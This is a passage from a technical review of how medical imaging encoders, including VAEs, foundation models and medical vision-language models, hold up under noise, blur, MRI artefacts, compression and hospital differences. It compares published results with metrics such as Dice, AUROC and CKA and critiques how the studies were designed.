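|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | Same source, clean | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Abdominal CT | Same source, 30% Gaussian noise | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Prostate MRI, Boston | Boston, clean | 0.80 | 0.82 |
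| Prostate MRI, Boston | Boston, 30% Gaussian noise | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Prostate MRI, Boston | Nijmegen | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Prostate MRI, Nijmegen | Nijmegen, clean | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Prostate MRI, Nijmegen | Boston | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Noise changed the ordinary U-Net's code far more than VQ-UNet's, but the U-Net's Dice score fell by only 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for VQ-UNet. One likely reason for the small drop is that both networks have skip connections, which carry detail from the encoder to the decoder around the bottleneck, so the outline does not depend on the code alone. Quantisation made results more consistent. On abdominal scans with 30% noise, the spread of Dice scores was 0.08 for the U-Net and 0.02 for VQ-UNet.

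Testing on scans from another hospital lowered scores much more than noise did. The Boston scans came from a 1.5-tesla scanner with a coil inside the rectum, and the Nijmegen scans from a 3-tesla scanner with a coil on the body surface. When trained in Boston and tested in Nijmegen, a U-Net's score fell by 0.25 and VQ-UNet's by 0.23, so the codebook barely helped. When trained in Nijmegen and tested in Boston, the codebook roughly halved the loss, from 0.20 to 0.11. Santhirasekaram and colleagues conclude that the new scans moved the codes beyond the tolerances, or that the codebook lacked the entries to represent those scans. They infer this from the falling scores. The two hospitals scanned different patients, so there was no clean copy of the same scan for comparing codes. Each validation set had only six prostate scans.

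Snapping can discard unusual anatomy as well as noise. The team compares the codebook to an atlas of normal anatomy and warns that it may work less well for highly variable targets such as tumours. *Retrospective motion correction in MRI using disentangled embeddings* (2025) uses codebooks to separate anatomy from motion artefacts. Its network removed ghosting from abdominal images with simulated motion, but also softened edges. Generative models use snapping to clean up codes instead of scans. *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?* (2026) notes that a code with some leftover noise still snaps to the correct entry.

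### Thirty training runs of one VAE

Most experiments test a single trained copy of an encoder, but another copy may respond differently. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) trained the same VAE 30 times, each with a different random seed, in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. This is not strictly a degradation experiment, because they altered the images by simulating disease, but it still compares codes before and after a known change.

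The training data were 545 brain PET scans from 302 healthy people. These scans show glucose uptake across the brain, which Alzheimer's disease reduces in certain regions. A VAE trained only on healthy brains should turn a diseased scan into a healthy-looking one, and the difference between the two marks the disease. For this purpose, the code should hardly change when disease appears, whereas a diagnostic probe can only detect a disease that changes the code.

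To score each VAE, the team lowered the uptake in healthy scans artificially and computed

```
ratio = error when starting from the diseased version / error when starting from the healthy scan
```

Both errors compare the reconstruction with the original healthy scan, so an error ratio of 1 is ideal. The ratio varied widely between seeds. To find out why, the team fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the healthy codes and another to the diseased codes, then measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between them. For a single code entry, the square of this distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Diseased codes were at least ten times as far from healthy codes as the codes of two healthy groups were from each other. The error ratio tended to be worse in runs where diseased codes were further from healthy ones.

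An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models* (Hassanaly, Brianceau and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict this. It simulated reductions in uptake of 5 to 70% and found that the codes hardly moved, lining up by severity next to the code of the original scan. But the study plotted only the two directions in which healthy codes vary most, and the codes had 256 entries, so they could have moved in directions the plot doesn't show. A distance ten times that between healthy groups can also be small compared with the differences between individual patients. Suppose the average codes of two healthy groups differ by 2% of the typical distance between patients, and disease moves every code by 20% of that typical distance in the same direction. The distance between the diseased and healthy averages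 is then ten times larger than that between the healthy groups, but each diseased code is still much closer to its own healthy version than to a typical other patient's code.

Senellart and colleagues tried two ways to make the VAE smoother. The first raises β, the weight on the KL term, from 0 to a high value three times during training. The VAE can learn good reconstructions while β is low, and the high values then force it to organise its codes. The second is the Sparse VAE, in which each entry's variance is proportional to the square of its mean:

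```
σ_j² = α_j · μ_j²
```

Training increases α_j, and with it the noise on entry j, unless the entry is useful for reconstruction. The decoder therefore learns to tolerate somewhat inaccurate codes. Camuto and Willetts found a similar effect with larger encoder variances.

On mild simulated disease, the original VAE had a ratio of 1.42. The best cyclical schedule lowered it to 1.35, and the Sparse VAE lowered it to 1.31. Average precision, which measures how well the output picks out diseased voxels, rose from 51% to 56% with either method. The Sparse VAE also reduced the standard deviation of average precision across the 30 seeds from 3.3 to 2.0 percentage points. Errors on healthy scans rose by only 2 to 3%. Developers often choose the model with the lowest error on healthy scans, but here that model had the lowest average precision, 48%.

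None of these gains carried over to real patients. The team tested all the models on 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 healthy people, using one score per scan, and every model had an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.810. A whole-scan score is a coarser test than locating diseased voxels, so it might not reflect better maps. But the experiment offers no evidence that moving diseased codes closer to healthy ones improves diagnosis.

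### Training on worst-case perturbations

Developers can also train an encoder on perturbed images to make its codes more stable. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* describes SRL-VAE, which retrains the encoder of an existing VAE and leaves the decoder unchanged. A search finds the change to an image, of at most 8 grey levels out of 255 per pixel, that most damages its reconstruction. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the altered image decodes to the clean original. Like r-robustness, this objective measures the code by its reconstruction. A penalty also keeps the codes of clean images close to their previous values, so that software built for the old encoder still works.

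The experiments used the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion and ordinary photographs. On photographs altered by PhotoGuard, a tool that adds faint patterns to disrupt AI editing, the reconstruction's peak signal-to-noise ratio rose from 19.67 to 27.23 decibels, which means the mean squared error fell by a factor of almost six. On clean photographs, the ratio rose from 23.68 to 24.46 decibels, but LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, worsened slightly from 0.14 to 0.15.

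Removing the penalty on clean codes raised the signal-to-noise ratio on clean photographs further, to 26.55 decibels, but worsened LPIPS to 0.23. An encoder can apparently reduce average pixel error while losing visible detail, which is a risk for medical use because the lost detail could include a small lesion. The evidence that the codes became steadier under random noise comes from plots that show tighter clusters. Nobody appears to have tested SRL-VAE on scans or trained a diagnostic probe on its codes.

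### Separating anatomy from image quality

A code can also record the degradation separately from the anatomy. *unORANIC* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and Ledig, 2023) uses two encoders. The anatomy encoder receives several distorted copies of one image, and training penalises any difference between their codes. The other encoder records what the first leaves out, such as contrast and brightness. Training requires no diagnostic labels because the software creates the distortions.

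The same team simplified the design a year later. *Unsupervised Feature Orthogonalization for Learning Distortion-Invariant Representations* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and Ledig, 2024) describes unORANIC+, which has one encoder and two decoders. The encoder receives a distorted image, and one decoder is trained to reconstruct that image while the other reconstructs the clean original.

Despite the paper's title, this code is not invariant to distortion, because the first decoder needs information about the distortion to do its job. The team confirmed that the code contains this information by training classifiers on the frozen codes. On 28 by 28 pixel images of blood cells, the classifiers detected distortions with an AUROC of 0.980 and recognised cell types with an AUROC of 0.994. The code must therefore change when the image degrades, but a classifier can learn to rely on the parts that describe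 the cell. A plain measure of representation sensitivity would treat all of this change as a fault in the encoder. In the team's tests with types of distortion not used in training, unORANIC+ was more robust than both its predecessor and a conventional classifier, ResNet-18, on all six datasets.

On larger images of 224 by 224 pixels, accuracy on clean images improved for some datasets and fell for others. Doerrich and colleagues report these AUROCs for disease or cell type:

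| Images | unORANIC | unORANIC+ | ResNet-18, trained from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.930 | 0.997 | 0.840 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.528 | 0.563 | 0.518 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Retina | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.684 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.774 | 0.757 | 0.794 |
| Skin lesions | 0.717 | 0.563 | 0.608 |

The team attributes the weak results for breast, skin and retina to the vision transformer, which tends to need more data than these datasets provide. On chest X-rays, the AUROC of 0.563 is close to chance, so the classifier would be of little use even if it were perfectly stable.

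Some encoders are designed to be sensitive to degradation. In *Motion Artifact-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning for 3D Brain MRI Motion Artifact Reduction*, Safari, Wang and colleagues (2026) used contrastive learning to train an encoder that responds to patient motion and is meant to disregard anatomy. It places two views of the same blurred patch close together and clean patches from other people far away. Such an encoder should score very badly on the usual measure of sensitivity, but a second network uses its code to remove the motion artefacts.

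### One code for several resolutions

Hospitals record scans at different resolutions. The usual remedy is to resample every scan to the same voxel size, which either discards detail or enlarges the image without adding any. Patel, Antonelli and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution Invariant Autoencoder*, adjust the encoder instead. An ordinary autoencoder with three layers halves the resolution at each layer, so a scan with 1 mm voxels yields a code with 8 mm cells. Theirs uses the shrinking factor

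```
factor per layer = ( voxel size of the code / voxel size of the scan )^(1/3)
```

For a scan with 2 mm voxels, the factor is the cube root of 4 (about 1.59), and the code again has 8 mm cells. During training, the team also encodes a low-resolution copy of each scan and penalises the difference between the two codes.

The experiments tested the codes on 1,134 brain MRI scans of people who were healthy, mildly impaired or had Alzheimer's disease. A classifier predicted the diagnosis from the frozen codes. The baseline was a standard autoencoder that needs resampled scans.

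| Classifier's training scans | Test scans | Standard autoencoder, AUROC | Resolution-invariant autoencoder, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution | High resolution | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| High resolution | Low resolution | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Low resolution | High resolution | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Low resolution | Low resolution | 0.72 | 0.77 |

When a classifier trained on high-resolution scans was tested on low-resolution ones, its AUROC fell by 0.10 with the standard autoencoder and by 0.02 with the new one. This is the clearest gain in diagnostic accuracy from any of these training methods, with no loss of accuracy on high-resolution scans. The comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the flexible resizing.

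In another task, reconstructing high-resolution CT scans from low-resolution copies, the new autoencoder did worse than a U-Net when the copies had voxels only 1.2 times as wide (27.85 against 28.41 decibels). It did much better at four times the width (25.64 against 19.90). Patel and colleagues acknowledge that true invariance is impossible, because a low-resolution scan lacks some detail. Alzheimer's disease shrinks large structures, which survive a loss of resolution better than a small lesion would. The low-resolution scans were also resampled copies of high-resolution ones, and real low-resolution scans may differ in other ways.

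### Blur and file compression

Few studies have blurred medical images and examined a VAE's code. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024) did so in *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, using a large public collection of chest X-rays reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. They gradually increased either Gaussian blur or pixel noise and recorded the encoder's standard deviations, averaged over all entries of the code. A larger average should indicate more uncertainty about what the image shows. In a standard VAE, the average stayed low and almost constant, even when the X-ray was no longer recognisable.

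The one-pixel VAE worked out earlier has the same property. Its encoder variance is v / (w² + v), where w is the decoder's slope and v is the assumed noise variance, so it does not depend on the image x. The model assumes the same amount of noise in every scan, so a degraded scan cannot increase the encoder's uncertainty. Nonlinear encoders could in principle learn to vary their variance with the image, but in these experiments they hardly did.

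Catoni and colleagues added one number s to the code, by which the decoder multiplies its whole output. In the one-pixel case, this changes the encoder variance for a given s to

```
variance = v / ( s² · w² + v )
```

With w = 2 and v = 1, the variance is 0.2 when s is 1 and rises to 0.8 when s is 0.25. If s is zero, the variance is 1, the same as before the encoder received any image. The modified VAE infers s from each scan, and the spread of its codes grew as the X-rays became blurrier or noisier. In one comparison, training it took about 10% longer. A hospital that used this spread to flag poor scans would get almost no warning from the standard VAE but could get one from the modified version. The chest X-ray experiment did not test diagnosis or measure how far the means of the codes moved.

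*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) measures how blurring ordinary photographs changes their representations in autoencoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. Over ten blur settings, the cosine similarity between the sharp and blurred representations fell from 0.966 to 0.790, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The paper describes this decrease as modest. But if two different photographs also have a similarity of about 0.8, the strongest blur changed the representation about as much as replacing the photograph with another would.

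Comparing decoded images instead of codes may hide the difference between a sharp scan and a blurred one, because the VAE blurs both reconstructions. According to *Variational Autoencoders for Medical Image Segmentation*, a review, blurry reconstructions are the most consistent limitation of VAEs. Training on pixel errors favours an average of all plausible images over a single sharp one.

The VAE literature seems to lack similar experiments with JPEG compression of medical images. MedVAE, the family of autoencoders from Varma and colleagues, compresses scans by encoding them as smaller grids, not with JPEG. The results for noise may not apply to JPEG, because the noise in these experiments was random, whereas JPEG errors depend on the image's content and follow the 8 by 8 pixel blocks that JPEG uses.

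### From one degradation to a new hospital

A degradation experiment alters only the image, so the degradation must have caused any change in the code or loss of accuracy. For example, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.68 when Patel and colleagues lowered the resolution of their test scans. Such a result has been shown only for the encoder, kind of degradation and severities tested. The 30-seed study suggests that it may not hold even for the same encoder retrained with a different seed.

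A new hospital has different patients as well as different scanners, and its patients usually have no matching scans from the original hospital. Scanning the same person on several machines would provide matching scans. Doerrich and colleagues show brain scans of one healthy man, which differ visibly in contrast and brightness even between two sites with the same scanner model. They use these scans to illustrate the problem, but tested unORANIC+ with synthetic distortions. Encoding such scans would measure how far a real change of scanner moves the code, but not the effect of differences between the hospitals' patients.

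In *Generative Latent Representations of 3D Brain MRI for Multi-Task Downstream Analysis*, smaller codes harmed mainly the reconstructions of unfamiliar scans. Differences between hospitals in scanners, patients' anatomy or both could have been responsible, but it is hard to tell which without matching scans.

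## Degradation experiments on large pretrained encoders

Most large pretrained encoders have no decoder, so researchers cannot decode a degraded scan's representation to see what information it has lost. They can instead compare it with the clean scan's representation, or measure how much accuracy drops on a task. Most experiments do only one of these, even though a large change in the representation does not necessarily cause a large drop in accuracy.

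### Seven artefacts and five brain encoders

In August 2026, Mielcarz and colleagues published a large comparison of representations using scans of 95 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, from six diagnostic centres in Nigeria. Each patient had four MRI sequences, which show the same anatomy with different contrast. The team applied seven artefacts at five settings each to all 380 scans and ran the resulting 13,300 corrupted volumes through five frozen encoders.

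The seven artefacts were blur, Rician noise, k-space spikes, ghosting, Gibbs ringing, a bias field and a gamma change. The bias field darkens the image smoothly towards its corners, and the gamma change alters the contrast by raising every brightness value to a power. The noise had a standard deviation of 7 to 15% of the brightness range, and the ghosting produced faint copies with 10 to 18% of the original's amplitude. The "clean" scans were already noisier than those in comparable Western collections, so the experiment measures the effect of further degradation on imperfect scans.

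### Measuring change with CKA and RankMe

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether scans keep their positions relative to one another. Let each row of a table X hold the representation of one clean scan, and let the same row of Y hold that of its corrupted copy. After subtracting the average of each column,

```
CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F )
```

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the corrupted representations have the same arrangement as the clean ones, apart from a shift, a rotation or a uniform change of scale. It is 0 if no entry of the clean representation correlates with any entry of the corrupted one.

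A probe trained on clean scans can fail on degraded ones even when CKA is 1. For example, suppose each code has a single entry, −1 for healthy patients and 1 for sick ones, and the probe diagnoses disease when the entry is above 0. If ghosting adds 3 to every code, the entries become 2 and 4, so the probe classifies every patient as sick. CKA stays at 1 because its calculation subtracts the average code, which removes the shift. Rotations can cause similar failures, because the probe's weights no longer match the entries they were fitted to.

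CKA also gives most weight to the features that vary most. Suppose that head shape accounts for 90% of the variance in a representation and an uncorrelated lesion feature accounts for the other 10%. If blur erases the lesion feature completely, CKA is still 0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.994. CKA can also drop when no useful information is lost. If an artefact adds an unrelated feature to a single-feature representation, with three times the variance of the original feature, CKA drops to 0.32, but a probe that gives the new feature no weight is unaffected.

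With few scans, CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations. If both representations spread their variance evenly over D directions, CKA for N scans is roughly D / (D + N). For 95 scans, that is about 0.10 when D is 10 and 0.76 when D is 300. Mielcarz and colleagues computed CKA without correcting for this, which favours encoders that use many directions.

RankMe estimates how many directions a set of representations uses. It starts from the singular values s_j of the centred table, which measure how widely the scans spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions:

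```
p_j = s_j / Σ_k s_k
RankMe = exp( −Σ_j p_j · log p_j )
```

The software adds a tiny constant to each p_j to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the total and the others for 10% each, RankMe is about 2.6. RankMe cannot exceed the number of scans, here 95. It describes one set of scans at a time, so swapping two patients' representations does not change it. It also treats all directions alike, whether they reflect a tumour or scanner noise.

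### How the encoders responded

The five encoders differed widely in CKA on T1 scans, and the pattern was broadly similar for the other three MRI sequences.

| Encoder | Network and training method | Training data | Relatively stable under | More sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | Large vision transformer, self-distillation | 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes of many organs | Noise, blur, gamma, ghosting, Gibbs ringing | Spikes and strong bias fields, with a gradual decline |
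| NeuroVFM | Vision transformer, joint-embedding prediction | 5.24 million neuroimaging MRI and CT volumes | Noise, blur, gamma, ghosting, Gibbs ringing | Spikes |
| Neuro-SimCLR | Convolutional network, contrastive | 44,958 brain MRI scans | Ghosting, Gibbs ringing | Noise, bias field, spikes |
| BrainFM | Convolutional network, several imaging tasks | About 7,800 real brain images, plus synthetic ones | Mild artefacts | Most stronger artefacts |
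| BrainIAC | Vision transformer, contrastive | 32,015 brain MRI scans | Few artefacts | Most artefacts; CKA near zero under spikes, ghosting and Gibbs ringing |

3DINO was the most consistently stable encoder and BrainIAC the most sensitive. 3DINO also had the highest RankMe, so the small-sample effect may have inflated its lead, but the published results do not show by how much.

In many cases CKA fell sharply while RankMe hardly changed. The artefacts rearranged the patients' representations without reducing the number of directions they occupied, so a team that monitored only RankMe would have missed the change.

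The team also mapped the representations in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. NeuroVFM's corrupted scans formed separate groups for different artefacts, even though its CKA was high for several of them. A shift shared by all scans with the same artefact would produce both results, and could cause errors in a probe trained on clean scans.

BrainIAC's preprocessing may account for part of its sensitivity. It rescales each scan using the average and standard deviation of the nonzero voxels. If a clean scan's background is exactly zero, the calculation uses only the head. Noise and k-space artefacts add small values to the background, which then enters the calculation. For example, suppose the brain fills a fifth of the volume and has an average brightness of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An average brain voxel becomes 0 after rescaling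 the clean scan, but about 1.8 after the mildest Rician noise. The encoder would then receive much brighter brain tissue than usual. This explanation would fit BrainIAC's stability under overall brightness changes, which the same rescaling cancels, but Mielcarz and colleagues did not test it.

### Segmentation of the same scans

To test whether the artefacts also disrupt a practical task, Mielcarz and colleagues ran TumorSynth, a network that outlines the tumour and 17 types of healthy tissue, on clean and corrupted copies of each scan. They measured the overlap between the two sets of outlines with the Dice score. Ghosting reduced the overlap most, with a mean Dice score of 0.79 at the mildest setting and 0.69 at the strongest, followed by Rician noise and then spikes.

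This ranking only partly matches the changes in the representations. Ghosting barely affected 3DINO, NeuroVFM and Neuro-SimCLR. Spikes substantially changed the representations of every encoder except 3DINO, but caused only a moderate loss of overlap. The rankings also depend on the strengths the team chose for each artefact.

TumorSynth uses none of the five encoders, so its scores cannot show whether a diagnostic model built on 3DINO would be more reliable than one built on BrainIAC, or whether CKA predicts reliability. The scores also measure consistency rather than accuracy, because an outline that is wrong in the same way on both copies scores 1. A direct test would be to train a probe on each encoder's representations of clean scans and then measure its accuracy on the corrupted scans.

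### Classification accuracy on corrupted images

In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) measured accuracy on 12 collections of medical images, from chest X-rays to blood cells. They matched the corruptions to the type of image, for example adding air bubbles to microscope slides and dark corners to skin photographs. They also applied JPEG compression and pixelation to every collection, and used five severities of each corruption.

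The team started with networks pretrained on everyday photographs and trained them further on clean medical images. The table gives balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each class averaged across classes, over all 12 collections.

| Network | Parameters, millions | Clean images | Corrupted images | Loss, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 62.3 | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 |
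| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 86.6 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 |

VGG-16 was the largest network and the most accurate on clean images, but it lost more than twice as much accuracy as the vision transformer when images were corrupted. DenseNet-121's accuracy fell by the most percentage points, but Di Salvo and colleagues call ResNet-50 the least robust because they measure each drop relative to AlexNet's. They divide a network's drop in accuracy by AlexNet's for each corruption and then average the ratios, so corruptions that hardly affect AlexNet can have a large effect on the average.

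The team then added these corruptions to the training images of a smaller network, ResNet-18, which raised its average AUROC on corrupted images from 0.841 to 0.933. When they trained it on some categories of corruption and tested it on another, the gain shrank from 0.092 to 0.040, so most of the benefit depended on testing with the same kinds of corruption used in training. RandAugment, a generic augmentation method not designed for medical artefacts, produced a similar gain of 0.039.

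### Vision-language models

Encoders trained by image-text matching can classify an image without a probe. The software compares the image's representation with those of phrases that name each possible diagnosis, and picks the closest. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested such models on five types of medical image, with seven corruptions at five severities. For each corruption c, they divided a model's total error over the severities s by that of CLIP, a general model trained on 400 million captioned pictures:

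```
CE_c = Σ_s error_{s,c}(model) / Σ_s error_{s,c}(CLIP)
```

The average over all corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. CLIP scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

The team's remedy, RobustMedCLIP, is a version of BioMedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million biomedical image-text pairs, tuned on a small share of the clean training images. The tuning uses low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix and trains two much thinner matrices whose product is added to it. At the team's rank of 16, a 768-by-768 matrix requires training 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. The results below are for tuning on 10% of the training images.

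| Images | MedCLIP | BioMedCLIP | UniMedCLIP | RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 106.9 | 112.4 | 104.5 | 70.1 |
| Breast | 74.1 | 88.9 | 104.7 | 68.2 |
| Chest X-ray | 97.3 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 78.0 |
| Retinal photographs | 226.6 | 372.3 | 100.3 | 134.1 |
| Retinal OCT | 94.2 | 103.7 | 99.9 | 69.0 |

RobustMedCLIP had the lowest error on four of the five image types. On retinal photographs it did worse than plain CLIP, although the paper's text describes its robustness there as superior.

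The measure also combines robustness with ordinary accuracy. CLIP classified only 17.8% of clean blood cell images correctly and 18.4% of corrupted ones, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. RobustMedCLIP's accuracy works out at about 80% on clean images and 43% on corrupted ones, far higher than CLIP's in both cases but with a drop of 37 percentage points. The comparison also favours RobustMedCLIP because the team had tuned it on labelled images from the collections used in the test. They did not tune the other models for this test, although UniMedCLIP's training data included MedMNIST, the clean version of MedMNIST-C, which covers the same five types. A fairer test of the remedy would compare RobustMedCLIP with the other models after tuning them on the same images.

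Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested BiomedCLIP and several chatbots that accept images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now several generations old. They used 100 healthy and 100 diseased images each for brain MRI, retinal OCT and chest X-ray. Weak artefacts, which left the images readable, reduced accuracy by an average of 3.34% for MRI, 9.06% for OCT and 10.46% for X-rays. These are relative changes, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.54 counts as 10%.

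Averages hide large differences between types of scan. Weak noise reduced BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 0.760 to 0.466, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. On brain MRI, its accuracy was 0.770 on the original images and 0.801 with weak noise, a difference within the margin of error.

Some artefacts seemed to improve accuracy. Cropping brain images raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 13.3%, perhaps because it removed empty background. A bias field raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.9%, but Cheng and colleagues counted refusals as errors and suspect that the model refused fewer questions. If so, the gain is weak evidence about its image encoder.

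The team also tested whether the chatbots would flag images too distorted to diagnose. On average, the chatbots flagged 19.4% of these images for MRI, 12.8% for OCT and 11.5% for X-ray, too few for a hospital to have relied on them to reject bad scans.

### JPEG compression

Few studies report how JPEG compression affects large medical encoders. The clearest results come from *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders*, by Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues (2025). They compressed 1,000 small images of tissue slides and, for three pathology encoders, measured the cosine similarity between each image's representations before and after compression. Separately, they measured how compression affected a network that outlines regions of breast tissue and glands in the colon.

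| JPEG quality | UNI, similarity | Phikon-v2, similarity | GigaPath, similarity | Breast tissue, Dice | Colon glands, Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.716 | 0.872 |
| 75 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.985 | – | – |
| 50 | 0.904 | 0.855 | 0.866 | 0.712 | 0.869 |
| 20 | 0.734 | 0.623 | 0.645 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.456 | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.835 |

At JPEG quality 50, the representations had clearly changed, but the outlines were almost as good as before. At quality 10, the outlines of breast tissue were much worse. The similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own because the study doesn't report a score for two unrelated tissue images. The results may also understate the effect of compression at quality 75, because compressing an image again with the same quantization step sizes changes little. The breast images had already been JPEG-compressed at that quality, and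 the images in the similarity test came from the same large archive.

Yellapragada and colleagues also passed images through three autoencoders, each with its original decoder and with one tuned for pathology. The six resulting reconstructions allow a rough check of whether changes in the representation track accuracy. The similarity between UNI's representations of the reconstructed and original images ranged from 0.733 to 0.978, and accuracy in recognising nine types of tissue rose in the same order, from 89.2% to 96.4%. The tuning used UNI's representations as a target, but GigaPath, which was not used in the tuning, gives the same order. The Dice score for breast tissue stayed between 0.712 and 0.715 for all six reconstructions, so similarity was almost no use for predicting it. These results compare reconstructions for a given encoder, and don't show that an encoder whose representations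 change less would be more accurate.

*Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports JPEG results for a much smaller network, trained to recognise findings in pictures from a swallowed camera. Its average AUROC was 0.751 on the original images, 0.747 at quality 50 and 0.718 at quality 25. A version that also received a computed map of likely blood scored 0.797 on the originals and 0.798 at quality 25. Under strong pixel noise, the ordinary network fell to 0.593 and the version with the blood map fell to 0.492, about the level of chance. The map is computed pixel by pixel, so noise corrupts it directly. Yang and colleagues tested only one training run of each version, but the reversal illustrates how protection against one degradation can increase sensitivity to another.

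### Representations with a built-in spread

Some image-text encoders output a bell curve for each entry, as a VAE does. Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedProbCLIP*, trained one to match chest X-rays with radiology reports. For an image with means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j, and a report with means ν_j and standard deviations τ_j, the distance is

```
d = ½ · Σ_j [ (μ_j − ν_j)² / (σ_j² + τ_j²) + log(σ_j² + τ_j²) ]
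```

A given shift in the image's means changes the first term less when the curves are wide. The logarithm penalizes making every curve wide, and training also includes a VAE's KL penalty.

Elallaf and colleagues trained four models with the same image and text networks, starting weights and data, so their experiment isolates the effect of the training method better than most. Two of the models represent each input as a single point, and two represent it as a bell curve. Within each pair, one model trained on a single X-ray and report text at a time, and the other on two views and two report sections. The table shows how often each model ranked an X-ray's own report first among all reports in the test set.

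| Representation | One view and one text | Two views and two texts |
|---|---|---|
| Single point | CLIP, 14.3% | CXR-CLIP, 17.1% |
| Bell curves | PCME++, 12.5% | MedProbCLIP, 21.0% |

Bell curves improved the result by 3.9 percentage points when training used two views, but lowered it by 1.8 points when training used one. Their benefit appears to depend on the richer training data.

Elallaf and colleagues tested robustness to blur, noise, rotation, and changes in brightness and contrast, measuring retrieval relative to each model's result on clean images. Noise reduced retrieval performance the most, and MedProbCLIP kept the largest share of its performance under it. Under blur, CLIP or PCME++ did better at some severities. Elallaf and colleagues dismiss those results as unstable rankings, but they trained each model with only one random seed, so they cannot tell how much MedProbCLIP's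 own curves would vary between training runs.

### Do larger or more specialised encoders hold up better?

The evidence does not support a general rule that more pretraining data makes representations more stable. NeuroVFM was trained on about 52 times as many volumes as 3DINO but was more sensitive to spikes. Specialisation did not guarantee stability either, since 3DINO was trained on many organs and was more stable than all four brain encoders. BrainFM's training included synthetic variations in image quality, but its representations changed considerably under stronger artefacts.

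Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, compared large and small networks on 40-by-40-pixel images of single cells. They fine-tuned the last block of UNI, a 303-million-parameter model pretrained on pathology images. They also trained a small ResNet and a small vision transformer from scratch, each with about 2 million parameters. The table shows how blur affected the macro-F1 score, which combines missed cells and false alarms for each cell type and then averages over types, with 1 being a perfect score.

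| Standard deviation of blur, pixels | ResNet | Small vision transformer | UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 0.917 | 0.780 |
| 0.4 | 0.552 | 0.913 | 0.779 |
| 0.8 | 0.528 | 0.843 | 0.673 |
| 1.6 | 0.445 | 0.598 | 0.465 |

Under the strongest blur, UNI lost 40% of its score, the small transformer 35% and the ResNet 20%, though the ResNet was the least accurate at every level. UNI's size did not visibly make it more robust, and under the strongest blur it was barely better than the ResNet. However, the task suits UNI poorly because the software has to enlarge each cell image to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes it unlike the tissue images UNI was trained on. Kagiyama and colleagues also split the data randomly by cell, so cells from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. This may have inflated the scores, particularly for networks trained from scratch.

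Pretraining on pathology images does not remove differences between hospitals either. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten encoders pretrained this way, and only one grouped images more by cancer type than by hospital.

These comparisons can refute the claim that size or specialisation guarantees robustness, but they cannot show whether either one helps. 3DINO differs from the other brain encoders in its training method, network size, range of organs and preprocessing. Any of these could explain its stability, and five encoders are too few to separate their effects. Even BrainIAC and Neuro-SimCLR, which both used contrastive training on tens of thousands of brain scans, differ in preprocessing and architecture, as one is a transformer and the other a convolutional network. Mielcarz and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison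 cannot isolate the effect of any single factor.

To isolate the effect of pretraining data, a team would have to keep the network, training method and preprocessing fixed and change only the data. Testing every combination of two networks, two training methods and two datasets would take eight encoders. The 30 training runs of one VAE described earlier show that the random seed matters too, so each encoder would need several pretraining runs, for a total of 40 with five seeds each.

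## Probing experiments: what diagnostic detail a representation keeps

In the linear VAE analysed earlier, the code was perfectly stable under blur because it contained no information about lung texture. Comparing clean and degraded representations cannot reveal such an omission, but a probe can help because it tests whether a classifier can find a particular detail in the representation.

### Small changes in chest X-rays

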